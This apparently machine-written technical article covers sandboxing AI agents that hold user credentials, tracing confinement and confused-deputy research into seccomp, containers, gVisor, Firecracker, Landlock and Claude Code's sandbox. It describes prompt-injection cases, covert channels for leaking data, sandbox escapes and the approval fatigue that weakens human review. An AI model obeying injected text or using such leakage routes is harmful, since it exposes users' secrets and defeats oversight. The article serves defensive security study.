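# Using containers, microVMs and seccomp to confine AI agents that hold a user's credentials

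## The confinement problem and the confused deputy, 1973 to 1996

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or calling online services, to carry out a user's task. Developers often run agents inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. They usually build sandboxes from containers, microVMs (small virtual machines) and the Linux filter seccomp. Engineers built these tools to run code from strangers without letting it damage the machine or other people's data. An agent, however, acts for the user and has the user's files, logins and network access because its work requires them.

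### A failing test and a pull request

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test and open a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before accepting. The agent runs on the developer's laptop, under the developer's account. It reads the error message and the source files, edits one of the files, reruns the test and sends the change to the service that hosts the code. That last step needs a credential (a password, key or token that proves to a service on whose behalf a request is made). The laptop already has the developer's credential for the code host, and very likely also has credentials for the company's cloud servers and for projects unrelated to the test.

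A program reads files, starts other programs and opens network connections through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks each request against the permissions of the account behind it. It therefore treats a command from the agent the same way as one the developer types.

How dangerous this is depends on the threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what the defender assumes the attacker can do. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes among the risks of agents deliberate misuse by the user, misbehavior by the model, and attacks that arrive through tools, files or the network. The developer with the failing test is honest, so misuse by the user does not apply here. The defender needs to protect the developer's private code and credentials, and whatever those credentials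 give access to. The attacker has no account on the laptop but can put text where the agent will read it, such as in a bug report, a library's documentation or a web page about the error.

Such text matters because of prompt injection, the name since 2022 for text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant never had access to the system.

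These attacks are possible because the developer's request and the contents of the files the agent opens end up in one stretch of text, and the language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Nothing in that process inherently marks which sentences are instructions and which are material to work on. Training a model to give priority to the real instructions, or labeling the outside material, makes an attack harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that no method will ever rule such attacks out.

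An injected instruction can make the agent send the developer's private files to an outsider, or use the developer's login to do something the outsider has no right to do, such as altering a different project. Computer scientists described both problems long before language models existed, and a defense against one may not prevent the other.

### Lampson's problem: a program that leaks

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a program, the customer, that calls another program, the service, and gives it data to work on. The person running the customer program did not write the service and may not trust it. Lampson assumed that an operating system could already keep the service from accessing any data the customer had not granted, but the service could still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to the service's owner. Bad work leaves evidence, because the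 person running the customer program has the wrong answers and can demand compensation, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson called the task of preventing the leak the "confinement problem". Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined confinement as allowing a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information.

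A service can leak a customer's data to the service's owner in many ways. It can store the data and return it when its owner next calls it. It can write the data to a file in its owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner checks from time to time, or it can send a message to one of the owner's running programs. Even if all these routes are closed, a paid service can encode some of the data in the customer's bill, because its owner has to receive a copy. A strict format for bills limits this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder.

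Lampson credits two subtler examples to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Some systems refuse to let one program read a file while another has it open for writing. A program can therefore send one bit by holding a file open for writing or leaving it closed, and a second program receives the bit by trying to open the file. With two more files as clocks, the pair can send a stream of bits. The service can also vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, and another program on the machine can read the message from changes in the system's performance. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code makes it reliable. Lampson called channels like this one, which were not meant to carry information, covert channels. The bill is a legitimate channel because the service is supposed to use it.

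The simplest remedy is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson dismissed this as impractical because it would forbid even system calls. A looser rule lets the confined program call others, provided that the customer either trusts them or confines them too. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it, and its developers have to find and block every channel. Lampson proposed masking for the bill and for covert channels, which means that the customer determines what goes into them. For the bill, the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount, and the service may refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system would have to enforce the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk accesses. Where that is too inefficient, a customer can settle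 for a cap on the channel's capacity and accept a small leak. Lampson offered all this as a plausibility argument, and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

The agent with the failing test can already leak data through its legitimate channel. It has to reach the code host because the developer wants a pull request. Masking helps control the destination, because the developer can fix in advance which project receives the change. It does little to control the contents, because a developer who could specify those in advance would not need the agent. If the agent copies a private key into the pull request, the key leaves through the legitimate channel.

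Lampson also worried about a different person, the owner of the service, whereas the developer has to worry about a third party who wrote a bug report. His rules still apply because he wanted to confine an arbitrary program and treated confinement as a constraint on how it runs, so it does not matter who wrote the program or why it went wrong.

### Hardy's compiler

In 1988, fifteen years after Lampson's note, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a loss in which nothing leaked. Hardy's "nearly true story" took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does.

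Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's programmers also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the billing file, BILL.

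A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then requested write access to that file from the operating system. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

Tymshare had meant the license for STAT, and it covered BILL only because the two files shared a directory. Later retellings often omit this detail and make billing one of the compiler's own tasks. Modern credentials also grant more access than a task needs. The developer's token for the code host may give access to every project the developer works on, although the failing test concerns only one.

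Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with proper access might want to put a file there. It could refuse BILL, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared in the directory. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone added the license. To notice the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

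Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its license. The compiler had no way to tell the operating system which authority a given request relied on. This confusion gives the "confused deputy" its name; the term means a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of the two authorities. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and other mechanisms governed authority over things other than files. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen "ands" and "ors".

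Confining the compiler would not have protected the billing information in SYSX, because the compiler had to write to that directory to do its job. It wrote elsewhere only when a user told it to.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

The weakness behind Hardy's story is called ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to doors without keys, which open by themselves for anyone allowed through. On Unix, for example, a program opening a file supplies only the file's name, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

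Systems of this kind keep an access control list for each file, recording who may use it. Miller and colleagues point out that in practice these lists name user accounts. Running programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep the lists current if each one needed its own entry. Any program a user runs therefore gets all of the user's authority. Hardy also noticed this, and called it the basis of Trojan horses, programs that secretly do harm with the permissions of whoever runs them. On the developer's laptop, the agent, the test it runs and every library the test loads can all open the file of cloud credentials by naming it.

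A capability joins the name of a resource to the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as an unforgeable ticket that gives whoever presents it access without further proof. With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a ticket for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A customer who wanted debugging output would have given the compiler a ticket for a file they could already write to, instead of typing a name. The compiler would have used its own ticket to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output. A customer without a ticket for BILL could not have asked the compiler to write there, so the compiler would not have needed to check for it.

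Hardy's employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle, so Hardy was not neutral. The paper reports good performance and a smaller system but gives no measurements. Its argument about the compiler does not depend on those claims, and ordinary Unix illustrates part of it. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a handle called a file descriptor, which it can pass to another program. That program can then use the file without naming it. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities.

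Critics had objected that if any holder of a capability can pass it on, nobody can confine a program that holds one, and nobody can take the capability back. Miller and colleagues reply that both objections wrongly assume anyone can copy a capability for anyone else. In most capability systems that engineers have built, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach, so a group of programs with no connection to the rest of the system cannot pass authority outside the group. An owner who may want to revoke access later can give out a capability for a forwarding object instead of the resource itself, then tell the forwarder to stop. This partly addresses Lampson's problem by limiting the spread of authority, but information may still leak through something like the speed of the machine.

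A program that uses capabilities can also still be a confused deputy if it tries each one until something works, as Miller and colleagues concede, so it has to keep track of what each capability is for. Hardy's compiler could have done that easily, because programmers had written separate code for statistics and debugging output. In an agent, a model chooses which authority to use, and it reads the developer's request and the stranger's bug report as one text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", and contrasts them with the classical confused deputy, which a programmer can repair. Giving the agent a capability for a single project would keep an injected instruction from affecting the developer's other projects, but the agent could still make a harmful change to the one it was working on.

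### Janus: confining the user's own helpers

Web browsers of the mid-1990s passed many downloaded files to other programs for display, such as Ghostview for PostScript documents or a player for videos. These helper applications were not written to do harm, but they ran under the user's account and opened files from strangers. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) assumed that a hostile file could take control of the program that opened it. This was reasonable because Ghostscript, which interprets PostScript, had more than 60,000 lines of code and implemented a full programming language with access to the file system. In older versions, a malicious document could start programs and read or overwrite the user's files.

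The operating system's own access controls could at best stop an attack from spreading to other people's accounts, and by then the attacker would already have the user's files. A firewall could not interpret every file format. Rewriting the helpers was too much work, and changing the kernel was inconvenient and risky. The Berkeley group instead wrote Janus, a separate program that stood between a helper and the operating system. They assumed that an application with suitably restricted access to the operating system can do little harm.

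Janus used a Solaris 2.4 debugging facility that lets one process watch and control another. When the helper made a system call that needed checking, Solaris suspended the helper and woke Janus. Janus checked the call and its arguments against a set of policy modules, each covering an area such as file paths or network connections. A later, more specific rule normally overrode an earlier, general one. If no module expressly allowed the call, Janus aborted it, and the helper got an error and carried on. Some programs retry forever after that particular error, so Janus killed a helper after 100 identical refusals in a row. If the helper started another program, Janus made a copy of itself to watch that program.

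The sample policy put the helper in its own directory with full access to the files there, and let it read a few files elsewhere, such as shared libraries. The only network connection it allowed was to the display, through a nested display server, because the X Window System gave every program on a display full access to all the others. Janus checked calls that opened files but let ordinary reads and writes through unchecked, because a program has to open a file before it can write to it. This also kept the most common calls at full speed.

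Five existing viewers worked normally under this policy. The group timed Ghostscript on seven documents and a video player on nine films, with 50 confined and 50 unconfined runs for each file, and found no significant slowdown. The evidence on security was thinner, consisting of some simple checks and a program of about 2,100 lines that outsiders were invited to read. *Secure Environment Java Security* (Brewer, 1998), lecture notes by one of the Janus designers, gives the aim as safety rather than correctness, meaning that the helper may be broken as long as it cannot hurt anything.

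This resembles the agent's case because in both, the user chose the program and wants it to work, the program has the user's authority, and the danger comes from what it reads. Janus's design also rested on the pessimistic assumption that an outsider might control the helper completely. For the developer, the equivalent assumption is that the author of the bug report may be able to choose every command the agent runs.

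Goldberg and colleagues wrote that Janus was inherently limited to programs that do not legitimately need many privileges. A viewer fits that limit because it needs only a window and a document, but an agent needs more. Under the sample policy, an agent could edit a copy of the code and perhaps run the test, but it could not reach the code host or a language model running on someone else's servers.

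The group ran into the same difficulty when they considered running the browser under Janus. A browser has to keep configuration files and caches and connect to the network, and they expected the network to be the hardest part. They suggested using proxies, which inspect and filter traffic, like those firewall makers had already developed. Janus pointed programs to a proxy by setting environment variables, which work only if the program consults them. It was still an open question how to force an uncooperative program to use a proxy.

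## What seccomp, containers and microVMs were built to stop, 2005 to 2020

Janus protected users from documents that strangers had written, but the Linux tools that now confine agents mostly grew out of the need to run strangers' programs. A company that rents out computers has to run its customers' code without letting that code take over the machine or read another customer's data.

Seccomp limits which requests a program can make to the kernel. A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine. gVisor and Firecracker put a second kernel between the program and the host, the machine that runs the sandbox.

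### Seccomp: four system calls for rented processors

Seccomp dates from 2005. *Seccomp and sandboxing* (Corbet, 2009) traces it to CPUShare, a side business run by the Linux developer Andrea Arcangeli, through which people could rent out their computers' processors. The owners needed strong assurance that the renters' code could not access the rest of the system.

In Arcangeli's design, a controlling program loads the stranger's code into memory, opens whatever files or connections the code may use, and switches seccomp on. The kernel then accepts only four system calls from that process: read, write, exit and sigreturn, which a program makes after handling a signal. The kernel kills the process if it makes any other call. The code can still calculate and exchange data through the file descriptors it already has, but it loses its ambient authority because it cannot open a file, start another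 program or contact a server.

CPUShare never became popular. In February 2009, after a security hole was discovered in seccomp, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wondered whether anyone used the feature. Google's Chrome developers were interested in it as a way to confine browser plugins on Linux. One of them, Markus Gutschke, liked seccomp because it was simple enough to verify easily. However, it allowed only four system calls, too few for a plugin. A separate monitor process could inspect the plugin's other calls and carry them out for it, but that was slow and awkward.

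Adam Langley, also at Google, proposed letting the program that sets up the sandbox choose the permitted calls. The kernel developer Ingo Molnar also wanted to check the calls' arguments, so that a process could, for example, read from only one particular source. A known difficulty was that a hostile program could change an argument stored in its own memory after the check and before the kernel used it. James Morris, who worked on Linux security, complained that people were again designing a security scheme on the fly "without a well-formed threat model". Molnar replied that this complaint applied to schemes for securing a whole system, whereas the aim here was only to restrict a program brutally and quickly.

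Linux gained adjustable seccomp filters in 2012. These are small programs that the kernel runs on every system call a process makes. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, a filter receives the call's number and arguments and returns an action. The kernel may allow the call, log and allow it, return an error, refer it to a supervising program, or kill the process. When several filters apply, the kernel takes the strictest action they return. Any program that the process starts inherits its filters, and a process can add filters but cannot remove them.

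A seccomp filter receives a system call's arguments only as numbers and cannot follow an address into the program's memory, so a program cannot get past it by changing an argument after the check. The filter also cannot check file names, because programs pass a file name as the address of a piece of text. A filter on the developer's agent could stop it from opening any file, but could not allow the source code and refuse the cloud credentials file, as Janus could by checking paths.

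Linux offers every program a large number of system calls, many of which the program will never use, and any of them may have a bug. Seccomp filters these calls to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can attack. The kernel's developers write that filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes, and they leave the logic of a program's behavior and the flow of information to other mechanisms. This is a large omission for an agent, because once it has an open network connection, it sends a test result and a private key with the same system call, and a filter that allows one allows the other.

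### Containers: separate views of one kernel

A container is a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own view of files, processes and the network. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) describes the two kernel features that make this possible. Namespaces control what a process can see, so a process in one container cannot interact with the files and processes of another. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and other resources a container can use. Docker, a popular tool for running containers, adds a virtual network interface for each container and a layered file system in which containers share read-only files and each one writes its changes to a private layer.

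Containers generally run with reduced privileges too. Linux divides the administrator's powers into units called "capabilities", such as the power to reconfigure the network, and an operator can withhold any of them from a container. Unlike the tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described, these capabilities do not refer to a particular file or other resource.

Docker also installs a seccomp filter, which by default blocks 44 of about 350 system calls. The blocked calls are obsolete, reserved for the administrator, or not covered by namespaces. Operators can set much stricter limits on a container. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for companies and developers that run its Claude models as agents, includes a sample container with no administrator powers, a read-only file system, no external network, and caps on memory and the number of processes.

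Even a strict container uses the host's kernel. A program that exploits a bug in that kernel may escape the container and reach everything else on the machine, and Docker's default filter leaves it about 300 system calls to try. The introduction to gVisor, a Google project, states that "Containers are not a sandbox" and advises against running untrusted code in a container without additional isolation (gVisor, 2025). gVisor's developers had an alternative to promote, but one large cloud company had already acted on the same concern.

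Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers "serverless" computing, in which customers supply short programs called functions and the cloud company decides which servers run them. At first AWS ran these functions in containers, with a separate virtual machine for each customer. Microsoft's Azure put containers from several customers on one kernel. Anjali and colleagues point out that a kernel bug could therefore have exposed Azure customers to one another, but not AWS customers.

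### gVisor: a second kernel in user space

gVisor's developers wanted to keep the convenience of containers and remove the direct contact with the host's kernel. They describe their goal in gVisor's *Security Model* as additional defense against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs. When a program in a gVisor sandbox makes a system call, a process called the Sentry intercepts the call and carries it out. The Sentry is in effect a kernel that runs in user space, where ordinary programs run. Google Cloud chose the language Go for it because Go prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C.

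The Sentry cannot open the host's files itself, so a separate process, the Gofer, opens them and passes back file descriptors. The Sentry uses its own code to manage network connections and assemble packets, and sends the packets through a virtual network device.

gVisor's Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some work. In the version that Anjali and colleagues examined, the Sentry offered programs 237 system calls and used 53 itself, or 68 if the operator let it use the host's network code. A seccomp filter limits it to those calls. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) report in *The True Cost of Containing* that the list leaves out the calls that open files and create network sockets because gVisor's engineers had identified both as common routes of attack.

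To reach the host, an attacker therefore usually has to take over the Sentry through one flaw and then find another in what the Sentry can reach. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* ranks an escape, in which code from the sandbox runs on the host, as the most severe kind of problem, and describes preventing escapes as gVisor's purpose. It treats a flaw in the Sentry as notable, but not as an escape by itself.

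gVisor's developers also write in its security model that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture", and they state what they leave to others. gVisor relies on the host to defend against attacks on the hardware, such as working out a secret from the processor's behavior, and on cgroups to stop a program from exhausting the machine. The operator has to set rules for the network. An attacker may not need to escape at all if the container can reach a vulnerable service over the network.

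A program under gVisor can do most of what it could do in an ordinary container, including reading and writing the files the operator has made available and connecting to the network. gVisor's introduction therefore warns readers not to confuse gVisor with tools that limit a service's access, and to be careful about which data they put within a container's reach. The *Performance Guide* gives the example of a trusted database, which may gain very little from the sandbox because the users' data is already inside and an attacker has no reason to break out. The agent with the failing test is in much the same position, because the developer's code is in the sandbox with it, and so is the login for the code host unless someone has kept it out.

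The second kernel slows some operations much more than others. Young and colleagues compared gVisor with Docker's standard engine in 2019. Starting and stopping a container took about as long in both, 1.12 seconds with gVisor and 1.01 with the standard engine. A simple request for the time of day took 0.29 microseconds in an ordinary container and 0.63 when the Sentry could answer it alone, but a version of the call that needed the Gofer's help took 45.5. Opening and closing a file took 216 times as long as in an ordinary container when the file was outside the sandbox, and 12 times as long when the Sentry kept it in its own memory. Large downloads ran at about a third of the normal speed. Pure calculation is not slowed, because the processor runs the program's instructions directly.

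Google has since reworked the file system. According to Google Cloud, the older version had to contact the Gofer separately for every directory in a file's path, so the factor of 216 applies to a design that has been replaced. Anthropic still warns that programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower, and that simple system calls take roughly twice as long. A test suite that loads hundreds of small files could run noticeably slower.

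### Firecracker: a virtual machine for each function

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate it from the host. A program called a virtual machine monitor sets it up and imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. Cloud companies had long used virtual machines to keep tenants (customers who share the same hardware) apart. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), the accepted view was that a company had to choose between virtual machines, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead. The paper, which came from AWS, describes that choice as unacceptable for a public cloud.

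A function on Lambda, AWS's serverless product, may use as little as 128 MB of memory, so a server with a terabyte has room for about 8,000 functions, and any fixed overhead is multiplied by 8,000. The functions come from different customers and may contain any Linux program. Agache and colleagues rejected containers because a system-call filter tight enough to protect the kernel would break some customers' programs. They rejected the usual virtual machine software, QEMU and KVM, because it was too big. QEMU is a general-purpose virtual machine monitor, and KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Together they came to more than a million lines of code and needed up to 270 different system calls.

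Firecracker keeps KVM and replaces QEMU. It has about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and 96% fewer lines than QEMU, according to its engineers' talk *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (2020). Most of the reduction comes from omitting features. A Firecracker microVM has a disk and a network card but no USB, video or sound, because serverless functions don't need them. Brooker later wrote that the project was unusual in explicitly aiming to be simple and to suit relatively few tasks.

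Each Firecracker microVM runs in its own process on the host. Before the customer's code starts, a program called the jailer places that process in namespaces and cgroups and drops its privileges. A seccomp filter then limits the process to 36 system calls and can also check their arguments. Firecracker thus uses the container's tools as a second barrier in case an attacker escapes the virtual machine.

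One of the principles AWS published for Firecracker is that customers' workloads are both "sacred", which means AWS must not touch them, and "malicious", which means it must defend against them. Firecracker enforces limits on disk and network use because its engineers did not trust the guest, the system inside the microVM, to limit itself. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) note in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* that the engineers also assumed an attacker might take over the guest's kernel while it was running. Firecracker's developers say it is safe for several tenants only if the operator has configured the Linux host well.

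Firecracker largely met its goals for speed and size. A microVM boots in about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the time to process the request. Each microVM adds about 3 MB of memory overhead to what the guest itself uses, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. AWS (2019) was slightly more cautious, advertising boot times under 125 milliseconds and overhead under 5 MB, along with a rate of 150 new microVMs per second on one host. The weak point was disk access, which reached around 13,000 operations per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Even so, by 2020 AWS was using Firecracker for trillions of requests a month.

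### How much of the host's kernel each design uses

Anjali and colleagues compared all these designs on the same hardware. They counted the system calls each may make to the host's kernel. They also ran four small benchmarks of the processor, network, memory and file writing, for ten minutes each, and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines of code ran at least once.

| Design | System calls allowed to the host's kernel | Lines of host kernel code that ran |
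|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux process | All, about 350 | 63,163 |
| Linux container | All except 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53, or 68 with the host's network code | 91,161 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |

The last column is surprising because gVisor and Firecracker, which both exist to keep programs away from the host's kernel, ran more of its code than an unconfined process did. Evidently, a short list of permitted calls can still lead to a lot of code. But the benchmarks were harmless programs, so the counts do not measure how much of that code an attacker could use. With gVisor or a microVM, the confined program cannot choose the exact arguments that reach the host, which makes a bug harder to exploit even if the faulty line runs.

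The designs can't be reliably ranked by the technology they use. gVisor's developers point out that the code that imitates devices for a virtual machine can be more complex than a simple system call, and Anthropic tells its customers that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor. Researchers did not study how well any of these boundaries holds against a capable model that tries to break it until later.

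### Malicious neighbors

Weissman and colleagues set out two threat models for clouds that use Firecracker. In the user-to-user model, a malicious customer runs code in one microVM and tries to steal or alter the data of a customer in another. The two microVMs may take turns on the same processor core or run at the same time on different parts of the chip. In the user-to-host model, the malicious customer attacks Firecracker, KVM or another part of the host's kernel. In both models, the attacker controls the application and the software that runs it, but not the guest's kernel, which the cloud company supplies. This attacker is slightly weaker than the one AWS had assumed.

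Weissman and colleagues studied attacks on the processor's internals. A processor saves time by guessing what a program will do next and by keeping recent data in small buffers. Both leave traces from which another program on the same chip can sometimes recover secrets. These attacks are related to Lampson's covert channels, except that the victim does not cooperate. AWS had explicitly included them in Firecracker's threat model. The researchers found that Firecracker itself adds almost no protection against them and depends on the settings of the host and guest kernels and on processor updates. AWS agreed that Firecracker does not protect against these attacks on its own, but maintained that further measures kept its own cloud services safe.

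This disagreement is about how well Firecracker separates one customer from the next. In both threat models, the attacker and the victim are on opposite sides of a boundary. Someone who writes a malicious bug report fits neither model, because they have no microVM and the data they want is in the same microVM as the agent that reads the report. If the agent then sends the developer's private files to an address the operator has allowed, Firecracker, KVM and the host's kernel have all worked as intended.

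### Capsicum and Landlock: programs that give up access

Another approach was to have a program restrict itself. "Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" presented one such system in 2010, and FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has included it since version 9.0. A program starts with all of its user's authority and opens the files and connections it needs. It then enters capability mode, in which it loses that authority and keeps only the file descriptors it holds. Each descriptor can have its own limits, such as read-only access. The program can no longer open a file by name, although another process can still hand it a new descriptor.

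Landlock brought something similar to Linux in 2021. A program lists the directories it will use and the kinds of access it needs in each, and the kernel then blocks those kinds of access everywhere else. The program needs no administrator privileges to set this restriction and cannot remove it, and any program it starts inherits it. The first version covered only files, and later ones added some control over network connections. Because Landlock's rules refer to places in the file system, they can allow access to the source code and block access to the file of cloud credentials, which a seccomp filter cannot do.

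Like Capsicum and Landlock, seccomp filters have a process restrict itself, but they restrict kinds of request rather than particular resources. Containers and microVMs differ more, because an operator confines the program without needing its help. This is necessary when the program belongs to a stranger who may be hostile. Capsicum and Landlock work best when the program's author is honest and worries that bad input might take control of the program. The author can have the program give up access before it reads that input.

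Janus addressed that danger, which the developer with the bug report also faces. A document viewer can open its one document, give up all other access and then start reading. An agent is harder to confine this way because it finds out which files it needs by reading other files, some of which a stranger may have written. It therefore has to keep broad access while it reads, or someone outside has to decide on each further request.

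### Five shared assumptions

The makers of these tools never published a common threat model. The five assumptions below are an interpretation of what they wrote and built, and some tools rely on them more than others do.

1. The code inside belongs to a stranger. Corbet describes seccomp as a way to run code from people the owner of the computer has no reason to trust, and AWS tells its engineers to treat customers' workloads as malicious. Such an operator gives the code as little as possible. Capsicum and Landlock are exceptions, since there the program's own author does the confining. The developer with the failing test chose the agent and wants it to succeed, and so gives it a copy of the code and a way to use the login.

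2. What matters lies outside the sandbox. gVisor's developers state this almost outright when they write that a trusted database may gain little from gVisor. Weissman and colleagues' user-to-user model does protect data inside a sandbox, but only from an attacker in a different one. It has no place for an attacker whose instructions arrive in the same sandbox as the data.

3. Harm requires crossing the boundary. gVisor's scale of severity puts escapes at the top, and the user-to-host model is about little else. The kernel's developers were more careful, because they explicitly left the flow of information to other tools. An operator who installs only a sandbox will not have those other tools. A private key in the agent's pull request would cross no boundary that a kernel or a virtual machine monitor enforces.

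4. The operator knows in advance what the workload needs. The kernel documentation recommends a logging mode with which developers can learn which system calls their application makes before they write the filter. Anjali and colleagues reason that calls outside a program's usual set should never occur, and that one which does may be a sign of compromise. This is the least secure of the five, because AWS designed Lambda to run any Linux program without knowing which calls it would make. But even AWS could settle beforehand which few devices a function would get. An agent may install a new tool halfway through its task, and the tool's unfamiliar system calls would look the same as those of an attack.

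5. The workload cannot influence whoever sets the policy. In gVisor's security model, the sandbox has no means of changing the limits on resources or the rules for the network, and a process under seccomp cannot remove its own filter. These protections deal with technical interference. They were enough for Lambda, where a customer's function never has a conversation with the engineer who configures the host. An agent writes messages to the developer all day, and in many products the same developer decides, on the strength of those messages, whether to approve the next command or grant wider access.

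## Sandboxes for agents on the user's own machine, 2023 to 2025

Before agents worked on people's own computers, chatbots ran code on their providers' servers. OpenAI gave ChatGPT this ability in 2023. When a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, for example, the model writes a short program and the provider runs it in a temporary container. The provider faces the same risks as a cloud company with many tenants, so it can use the same defenses.

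### Code on the provider's servers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company's chatbot, claude.ai, runs Claude's code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session. Anthropic wanted to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers apart, as AWS had with Lambda. Before the launch, most of the security work went into network settings, authentication between internal services, and the software that coordinates the containers. gVisor and seccomp had faced well-funded attackers since long before agents existed, so Anthropic's reviewers concentrated on the newer parts that the company had written itself.

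The old assumptions hold fairly well here, because most of what an attacker would want, such as other customers' data, lies outside the container. The exceptions are the user's uploaded spreadsheet and connectors, which link claude.ai to the user's accounts on other services. Without connectors, the blast radius (the most damage an agent could do with everything it can reach) is small. The agent is also less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and cannot open files on the user's computer.

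Coding agents can also run on a provider's servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase can use the network to install the software a project needs. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This suits projects whose required software the developer can list beforehand.

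### Asking before each action

A developer fixing a failing test may prefer to run the agent on their laptop, where the code, tools and logins already are. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the laptop and can use the developer's files, network and shell (the program that carries out typed commands). Anthropic launched it with the simplest defense it could think of, which let Claude read files freely but made it ask before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. The company considered this workable because most users were developers, who can read shell commands and already install packages written by strangers several times a week.

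A permission prompt is weaker than an isolation boundary, which the operating system or the hardware enforces around a sandbox. Claude Code still offers approval by prompt as Manual mode, and Anthropic warns that a shell command the user approves there can write anywhere the user's account can. The user also sees only the text of the command, so when it runs a test suite, they can't tell from the prompt whether someone has tampered with the tests.

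Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic's usage records showed that people approved about 93% of prompts, and the company concluded that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone does not prove this, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides stronger evidence. By then users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work.

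Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They blocked about 17% of such commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

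These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits fatigue, and so do users' settings. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands skip the prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole language interpreter, such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

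Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They let it work and stepped in when it went off course. To do this, a user must notice the problem in time, which becomes harder as agents write longer commands and several work at once.

### How Claude Code's sandbox works

In October 2025 Anthropic added a second defense, announced in *Beyond permission prompts*. The operating system would limit what a command could reach, and commands could run within those limits without a prompt. The steps below follow Anthropic's current documentation.

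Claude Code runs outside the sandbox and starts the model's shell commands inside it. The limits also apply to every program those commands start. On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing framework built into the system. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool that sets up namespaces without needing administrator privileges. The Linux version therefore shares the host's kernel and carries the same risk of escape as a container.

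By default, a command in the sandbox can write to the agent's working directory, a temporary directory, and any others the user has added. It can read nearly everything on the computer, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block, so the user has to name them. Even in the working directory, the sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings, the shell's startup files, and hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Otherwise a confined command could plant code there that later ran with the user's full authority.

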